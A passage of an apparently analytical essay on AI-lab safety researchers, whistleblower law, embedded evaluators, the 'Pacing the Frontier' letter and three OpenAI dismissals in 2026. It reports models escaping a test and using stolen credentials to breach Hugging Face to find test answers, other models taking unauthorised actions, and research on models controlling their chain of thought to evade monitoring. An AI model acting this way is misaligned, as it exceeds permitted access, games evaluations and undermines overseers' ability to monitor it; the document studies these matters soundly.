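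OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. Its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, in the same list as fraud and theft. Labs have also resisted making protections compulsory. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. (Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53 before it passed.)

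### What the law protects

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers employees of companies that develop the most powerful models, if their jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

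The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company may not punish the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

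The largest developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them every month on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them. But the act leaves out contractors and many engineers, who must rely on California's older whistleblower law. That law covers every employee but mostly concerns suspected violations of law, so an engineer who thinks a legal product is dangerous has much weaker protection.

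OpenAI's policy is broader than SB 53 because it covers all staff and any risk of harm. But AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no enforceable rights, since American technology companies generally keep the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI also cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

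New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. Legislators removed its whistleblower section before passing it, so staff in New York depend on the state's general employment law. That law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would ban retaliation for good-faith reports of AI risks and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements or compulsory arbitration to block them. Employees who won a case could receive double back pay. AIWI describes the bill as still moving through Congress. The Center for AI Policy argues in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* that existing law leaves a gap in protection for AI employees, and it urges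 Congress to pass the bill. The bill would fill much of that gap, but it mainly protects reports to employers, regulators and Congress, and would not give staff a general right to inform campaigners.

European Union law goes further. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the directive sometimes protects people who go public. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy explains that disclosure to the media or civil society organisations may be protected in limited circumstances:

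- The employee has already reported the problem internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The employee reasonably believes that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy the evidence.

Most Google DeepMind researchers in London fall under British law instead, which also allows disclosure beyond regulators in some cases. The employee must usually show that the choice of recipient was reasonable, and a court may not agree that a campaign group was a reasonable choice.

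### What staff cannot safely tell a campaign group

In the United States, whistleblower law generally does not protect a lab employee who gives a campaign group confidential information directly. This remains true even if the employee acts in good faith and the concern turns out to be correct. The unprotected disclosures include:

- unpublished test results or incident reports
- drafts of a safety policy, or an account of who supported and opposed it
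- the lab's plans for answering a campaign
- code, training methods and other trade secrets.

Confidentiality rules at AI labs cover several of the kinds of information a campaigner would find most useful. Insiders in the French LGBT movement could measure discrimination by surveying their own members, but a safety researcher's evidence usually belongs to the employer. Unlike survey results, details of how a model fails could also help criminals or competitors. Labs therefore have good reasons for some of this secrecy, even though the same rules can hide embarrassing facts.

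An employee can discuss published material with campaigners and give a personal opinion, but could still be dismissed for it, since an American employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, which helped the two dismissed Amazon employees. It is much less clear that a model's danger to the public counts as a working condition.

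An employee who wants to help an outside campaign could still report the problem to the attorney general and let campaigners press for an investigation. But the campaigners would have to do so without seeing the evidence, and the employee couldn't safely give them confidential details from the report.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Embedded evaluators give staff an authorised way to discuss confidential matters with outsiders. They work for an external evaluator but have inside access to the lab, with its consent. In this they resemble the Climate Corps fellows, but their main task is to examine the host rather than advise it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees.

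Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026 and also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit, employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

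Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Both work inside the institutions they examine, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to give it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A report METR published on 5 November shows what the redaction rule can mean in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted most of the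 evidence METR found most informative.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Even a narrow redaction rule can remove a lot of useful evidence, because the most informative evidence is often the most commercially sensitive. But METR could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that evidence was missing, which gave the committee something specific to ask about.

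OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own subject. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so campaigners may learn less from its work.

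Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and controls what it writes, but it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also ask it to redact intellectual property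 and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns on site.

Some of these limits matter less inside OpenAI, because the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. If Transluce disputes access or redactions, it starts with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. When an employee reports a safety concern under OpenAI's policy, the Compliance team decides whether the report reaches the committee. An outside evaluator may therefore have an easier time bringing a problem to the directors than an employee would.

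Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The most important rule for insider activists is that Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

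This rule is reasonable because one employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it also means a researcher can't rely on Apollo to make a warning public. Asking OpenAI to confirm the warning would reveal what somebody had told the evaluators, and on a small team managers might guess who it was. A researcher may do better to point Apollo to a record it can check itself, if its agreed access covers that record.

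In September, before either company announced its terms, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. OpenAI's pilots are too short to count as continuous, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce also plans to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Campaigners could use that list to ask for specific changes before the next assessment begins, without relying on an employee to leak documents.

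## What happened when lab researchers sided with or worked with outsiders in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, researchers at AI labs signed a joint letter that campaign groups helped organise, criticised their employers in public, argued inside OpenAI for working more closely with state lawmakers, and helped outside evaluators investigate a serious incident. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of these researchers.

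The outsiders included campaign groups and lawmakers who wanted the labs to change, journalists who wanted to find out what the labs were doing, and evaluators, such as METR, that a lab had invited. A researcher who briefs an invited evaluator may just be doing their job, but giving the same information to a journalist probably breaks a company rule.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test. A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

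The letter warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It also argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI research.

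The letter asked for the means to slow down later, without asking any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, according to the letter that Korbak and colleagues, including Wang, wrote after their dismissal.

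The choice of word mattered because critics outside the labs had long called for a pause, which many employees opposed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that people could sign because the letter separated pacing from pausing, and building the tools from using them. This is the step in which an insider restates an outside demand in terms that colleagues accept. As at Novo Nordisk, the new terms weakened the demand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He said readers might take "emerging risks" to mean recent break-ins, while some signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

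The signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of support for preparing for a slowdown than of support for the slowdown itself.

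The table shows how many employees had signed the letter by the evening of the first day. Andrew Trask compiled the figures, which Mowshowitz quotes, by comparing the names on the letter's website with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
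| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough. The employee counts include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. The Google signatures include people from other parts of the company, so DeepMind's own share was probably below 1.9%. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed on the first day, though some may not have heard about the letter yet. More people signed later, and the total had passed 1,300 by September.

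### What it meant that a chief executive signed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

In effect, employees, executives and campaigners used the letter to lobby the government together. This makes it very different from the letters Google's employees wrote about military work, because employees who sign the same letter as their chief executive are not putting pressure on him. The letter also can't have produced Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, which the company had already made on 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier.

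The labs also risked little by endorsing the letter. A slowdown that applied to everyone would not put any one lab behind its competitors, and the letter left open whether a slowdown would ever happen. OpenAI's endorsement refers only to "some point in the future" when progress might be too fast, and gives no test for recognising that point.

The executives' approval probably made it safer to sign the 2026 letter. When 13 current and former employees published the Right to Warn letter in 2024, only one current employee gave his name. A saved copy of the 2026 list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 letter asked the companies themselves for concessions. Almost a quarter of the 2026 signatories still stayed anonymous, even though two of the largest labs had endorsed the letter.

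It is hard to find a company policy that the letter changed. OpenAI paused some training in the same period, but Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced the pause, and he was already talking about it within two days of the letter's publication. The pause was also limited, since OpenAI began training a new, significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

The letter may be more useful as a record, because campaigners can now quote Anthropic and OpenAI on the need for tools to slow AI down, much as Gildan's critics could quote the company's code of conduct. But Gildan's code covered its own factories, while the letter calls for government action, so a lab can blame the government if nothing happens.

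### A resignation at Anthropic

On 7 September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed the July letter. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first because they trusted no rival to do it as carefully.

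Two senior colleagues supported parts of the researcher's warning without resigning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) once AI is far more capable than humans. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. He said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

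The outsiders in this case were the press and the public. Coxon mainly appealed to researchers at his own lab and others to call for different working conditions in the industry. There is no sign that he was acting for a campaign group or relaying a particular demand from one, so it is difficult to say what a concession would have looked like.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the same month. The timing alone isn't enough to credit Coxon, because Anthropic's own models had also taken unauthorised actions in the real world, and outside experts had been asking for deeper access. His resignation may have added to the pressure, but there's no good evidence of how much.

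The episode shows that senior staff could criticise Anthropic harshly and publicly while still working there. Hubinger and Marks gave opinions about risk without revealing confidential documents, which is roughly the distinction in Anthropic's policy. Their seniority probably helped too, so a junior engineer could not safely assume the same treatment.

Their comments may also matter to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies that do so must disclose serious risks. Leaving extinction out of those disclosures would be awkward after the head of alignment science had estimated its probability.

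### OpenAI's change of position on state laws

OpenAI's dealings with state lawmakers come closer to the pattern in the LGBT campaigns, in which outsiders press a demand, insiders support it and the company changes its position. By the start of October, OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favours the AI industry and that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised.

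Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. They have a reason to overstate their part, but two other sources also describe researchers as influential. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington. The second source dislikes the researchers' influence and so has less reason to flatter them, but might still exaggerate that influence to explain a frustrating negotiation.

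The researchers had influence mainly because they would be hard to replace. The most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and labs were competing to hire them. In the simple model given earlier, the harm from refusing a demand now includes the chance that these researchers leave for a rival. OpenAI also let its researchers argue about AI in public, so executives could see how many of them disagreed with company policy.

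An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. This resembles the business reasons executives gave Raeburn for granting domestic partner benefits. It could also be true, since the Hugging Face incident would have given OpenAI's executives a reason to reconsider even if no researcher had spoken up.

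Curi also cautions that executives had adapted as the political backlash to AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. Once some regulation seemed inevitable, companies tried to shape the rules in their favour instead of simply opposing them. Backing a bill at the last moment fits this account well, because a company that expects a bill to pass gives up little by supporting it and may gain some goodwill.

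The evidence that the researchers had influence is probably stronger for the donation than for the bills, because they had criticised the particular group involved in the donation, whereas many people were pressing OpenAI over regulation in general. But the donation was Brockman's decision, and dropping it did not commit OpenAI to anything. For the bills, public backlash and the researchers most likely both mattered, with the researchers making the change quicker or larger. Comparing OpenAI with a lab that faced the same backlash but had quieter researchers would help to separate the two effects.

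### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 29 September, Brockman signed the White House accord on working with independent evaluators. Two days later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety.

All three knew the wider field well. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to agree on commitments about monitoring their models. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

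OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 9 October it added that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not specify the violations or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

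The researchers each describe a different reason:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the three researchers' letter, he was working with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared anything.
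- Wang says that the reason OpenAI gave her was access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She says that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information for an article about OpenAI's Astra model in *The Information*, a technology news site. The article, published on 1 September, raised concerns that the model would be harder to monitor. The researchers say they had no motive for the leak, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. If so, a leak to the press made it harder for insiders to work with other outsiders, their counterparts at competing labs.

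The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because talking to METR could have been Korbak's job and he could still have told METR something he had no permission to share. The dispute is partly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear, whereas the researchers say the company was still working out its rules for the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. The written rules and a list of what each person shared would settle much of this, but neither is public. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way, since employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals for legal reasons.

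Wang's case also differs from the other two because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with outsiders. Only Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their outside contacts.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly sharing it. The contrast is striking, but it assumes that the researchers shared only what the promise covered, which is the point in dispute. (All three authors are critics of the labs. Turner is the researcher who tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal.)

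Being hard to replace did not protect these three. The company had just changed its position on state laws, partly at its researchers' urging, but it still dismissed safety staff over how they handled information. No public account suggests that the three were dismissed for helping a campaign group. The outsiders Korbak and Balesni mention were evaluators and other safety organisations, and at least one of them, METR, was working with OpenAI's consent.

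### The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies

On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Publishing it gave the press and the public a way to check what these bodies did next. The researchers also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter widely among its staff, who they said had become afraid to speak. The letter recommends keeping the promise to embed outside evaluators, preserving people's ability to monitor the most capable models, and supporting open discussion between OpenAI's researchers and outside safety organisations.

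**Embedded evaluators.** The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations in its November pilot.

But the access it gave them fell short of what Altman had promised on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained later that month why employee-level access mattered. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. The November agreements let evaluators examine models during training. However, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and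 that none could read staff's internal messages about their work.

Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that there was no standard yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord was less demanding than that promise, so OpenAI could plausibly say it had kept its word.

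The researchers' letter can't have caused the original promise, which came almost four weeks earlier. It may have made the promise harder to drop, because reporters compared the November agreements with what Altman had said and asked for or quoted Korbak's verdict. But the accord and Anthropic's more generous arrangement with METR also put pressure on OpenAI to keep the promise.

The dismissed researchers wanted OpenAI and other leading companies to stop making changes that weaken chain-of-thought monitoring for as long as they depend on it for safety. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read it to check whether a model is planning something harmful.

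On 10 November, OpenAI published evidence that the problem was real in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Korbak as an author for work he did before he left. The study used two indirect measures. One was how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which may let it reveal less of what it is doing. The other was how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, which might help it hide something.

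Models that predicted text better, or had certain design changes, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. The study concluded that, although both measures are imperfect, models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. So OpenAI was still willing, after the dismissals, to publish an unwelcome safety finding and credit one of the people it had dismissed.

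The company also proposed industry-wide rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed certain levels of ability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the proposal and notes that it does not settle where the first level should be or what a company must do to pass. OpenAI also published figures on how well its models had predicted text over time. Given the November study, outsiders could use these figures as a rough warning that monitoring is about to get harder.

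This meets about half of the recommendation. The researchers wanted companies to coordinate, and OpenAI now had a proposal for that. They also wanted OpenAI to stop making the problem worse in the meantime, but the proposal did not commit the company to doing so. As with the July letter, OpenAI supported a limit that would also bind its competitors.

The dismissed researchers may deserve some credit for the proposal, though probably more for their earlier work than for the letter. Balesni had been discussing such commitments with executives and other companies before OpenAI dismissed him. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination on 6 September, more than three weeks before the dismissals. Because a senior executive was already in favour, it is hard to know how much difference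 anyone else made.

The third recommendation, on working with outside organisations, had made the least visible progress by early December. The researchers asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It is unclear whether any of the three bodies replied.

OpenAI's statement that it had not dismissed anyone for speaking out offers some of the reassurance they wanted. In its Raising Concerns Policy, the company had also promised since January to protect people who report concerns in good faith. But neither covers what a researcher may discuss with an outside expert during ordinary work, the situation Korbak and Balesni say they were in.

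OpenAI did set a clearer rule for one kind of outsider. It approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and the rule spares employees from having to guess whether they can talk. But an engineer who isn't on the list and worries about how a manager will react can't have a serious conversation with Apollo without the company finding out.

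## Can lab safety researchers act as brokers for outside campaigners?

Lab safety researchers can take a campaigner's demand to their managers, but they usually can't tell the campaigner what the managers said or why. The table compares them with three groups from the earlier cases on six conditions that seem to have mattered there. The entries are judgements based on those cases, since no study has measured all six conditions.

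| Condition | LGBT employee groups | Climate Corps fellows | Google staff opposing military work | Lab safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aims with outsiders | Strong | Strong, since EDF recruits them | Strong on military contracts | Partial: they agree on the danger but often not on stopping |
| Standing in the company | Volunteers, often in a recognised network | Invited guests for ten weeks | Skilled staff with no role in choosing contracts | Safety is their job |
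| A commitment to invoke | Diversity or equal treatment policies, often vague | The project plan the host agreed | The weapons pledge, until 2025 | Detailed safety policies, which labs can rewrite |
| A body that can decide | Personnel departments and executives | The host's managers | Executives, and sometimes an ethics review | At OpenAI, a board committee that can delay a release |
| Protection from dismissal | Varied by state and country | Hardly needed | Weak | Good for some reports to authorities, otherwise weak |
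| Freedom to share information | High | Fairly high within EDF's network | Low on contracts | Low |

Lab researchers have the best standing of the four groups and probably the most detailed commitments to cite. They are weakest at sharing aims and information with outside campaigners. The LGBT groups had nearly the opposite strengths. Most members had ordinary jobs and no authority over benefits, but they wanted what the outside groups wanted and could tell them almost anything useful. So a researcher could have a lot of influence inside a lab and still be a poor broker, because campaigners gain little from a go-between who wants a different result and can't report back.

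### What gives lab researchers influence

Executives know that the best researchers are hard to replace. Curi writes that any deal the companies make, with each other or with a government, will also have to satisfy their top scientists. Researchers had already complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages from OpenAI. On 1 June, four months before that article, the company's chief strategy officer had shown staff a preview of a blog post, so he or she presumably cared how they would react.

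However, the people who make models more capable may hold much of this leverage, because a lab that loses one of them can fall behind its rivals. Losing a safety researcher might even let a lab release its next model sooner. The October dismissals at OpenAI are consistent with this concern. Safety researchers may need allies among the colleagues who train the models, and the July letter suggests that they could find some.

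Safety researchers also have an official reason to raise the subject. Proposing a new test or arguing that a model isn't ready is part of their job, whereas Google engineers who objected to a military contract were stepping outside theirs. But the employer defines the job, as universities did for their recycling coordinators. Someone hired to test models for deception can easily say that a test is inadequate, but has less of a mandate to say that the company should not train the next model.

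A researcher who got a demand to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would also find at least one sympathetic listener there, Paul Christiano, who already understands why people worry about AI.

Safety researchers could also use their lab's public statements to support a campaign's demand. Stop the AI Race, a campaign group, planned rallies outside three San Francisco labs in March 2026 to demand only that every chief executive commit to pausing development of the most advanced AI if every other lab does the same. SFist (2026) reports that the group cited Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. A DeepMind employee could have quoted him to a manager without appearing to bring in an outsider's demand.

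Labs can also take promises back. Trazzi (2026), who organises the group's protests, notes in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In another post, Trazzi argues that executives who say what they "expect" to do have not committed to anything. That seems right, and it suggests that insiders could make a modest but useful contribution by getting firmer wording into a policy while managers are still drafting it.

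### What holds them back

A researcher can act as what Gould and Fernandez call a gatekeeper, bringing an outside demand to management, but confidentiality usually prevents them from acting as a representative, who tells outsiders where the company stands. When the lab refuses, the campaigners may never learn whether the problem was cost, security or one stubborn executive, so they can't adjust the demand. The Twin Cities alliance worked partly because employees who had failed at one company told those at the next what management had objected to, which a researcher at OpenAI can't safely do for one at Google DeepMind.

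Staff paid in company shares have a personal stake in the campaign's failure. If a researcher holds shares worth $5 million and a successful campaign would reduce the lab's value by 4%, helping the campaign would cost the researcher $200,000, even if nobody found out. Most campaigns would probably affect a lab's value much less, so the larger effect may be on how staff think about the question. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. His former colleagues still stand to gain from a higher valuation.

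Owning shares can also make it easier to speak up. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among top researchers' perks. Shares become an employee's to keep once they vest, so a researcher whose shares have vested gives up less by leaving. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, their staff may also be able to propose shareholder resolutions, as Amazon's employees did.

A subtler problem is that people who think nobody should build very powerful AI seldom apply to build it, and employees who come to that view often leave. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, has benefited from this. Its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the industry before leaving, according to PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. They might have made determined insider activists, but they no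 longer have an employee's access to managers.

Researchers who stay may also change. In a discussion with Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, a former OpenAI employee said that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone. The former employee also thought that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who believe they are immune (Elmore). Meyerson and Scully described the same kind of assimilation, but the sums involved here are much larger.

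*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes reducing the personal risk through a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to make a personal sacrifice to slow down capabilities research once an agreed condition holds. Suppose 300 researchers would each stop work if at least 250 others did, but none would go first. All 300 would keep working without a pledge, but they could safely sign one that took effect at the 251st signature. The paper argues that even before the pledge took effect, the number of signatures would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, because signers agree to a personal sacrifice. It also recommends surveying researchers to find out under what circumstances they would act. That seems a sensible first step, because if organisers set the threshold too high, the pledge would mainly show how few people had signed.

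### The gap in aims

In 2026, campaigners and lab staff made demands that differed in strength. The July letter asked governments to help build the means to slow AI development. Stop the AI Race wanted chief executives to promise to stop if everyone else did. In October, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze, along with new rules from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

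Not all lab staff hold moderate views. Leo Gao, who signed the July letter while working at OpenAI, compared an explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies must coordinate to slow down to survive, Axios reported. By late November, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought that AI had crossed a critical threshold and that all new training should stop. Others still believed that people would always be able to control the models, however powerful they became. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) draws this account from an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Such interviews show that some employees hold these views, but not how many, and worried employees may have been more willing to talk.

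The campaigners are more flexible than their slogans suggest. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a pause as a way to prevent catastrophe, and say that PauseAI would back a better one if it emerged. They organise around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. They also agree that a lab or country pausing alone is not a long-term solution, which is close to what the signatories of the July letter argued.

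Both sides could still support some demands, such as a conditional commitment to pause or earlier publication of safety tests. Their disagreement matters more once the lab has made a concession. A researcher who wants safer development might regard published tests as a success and move on, whereas PauseAI would regard them as a step towards a treaty. Management should therefore doubt any researcher who promises that publication would end the protests.

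### What campaign groups think of lab staff and have tried with them

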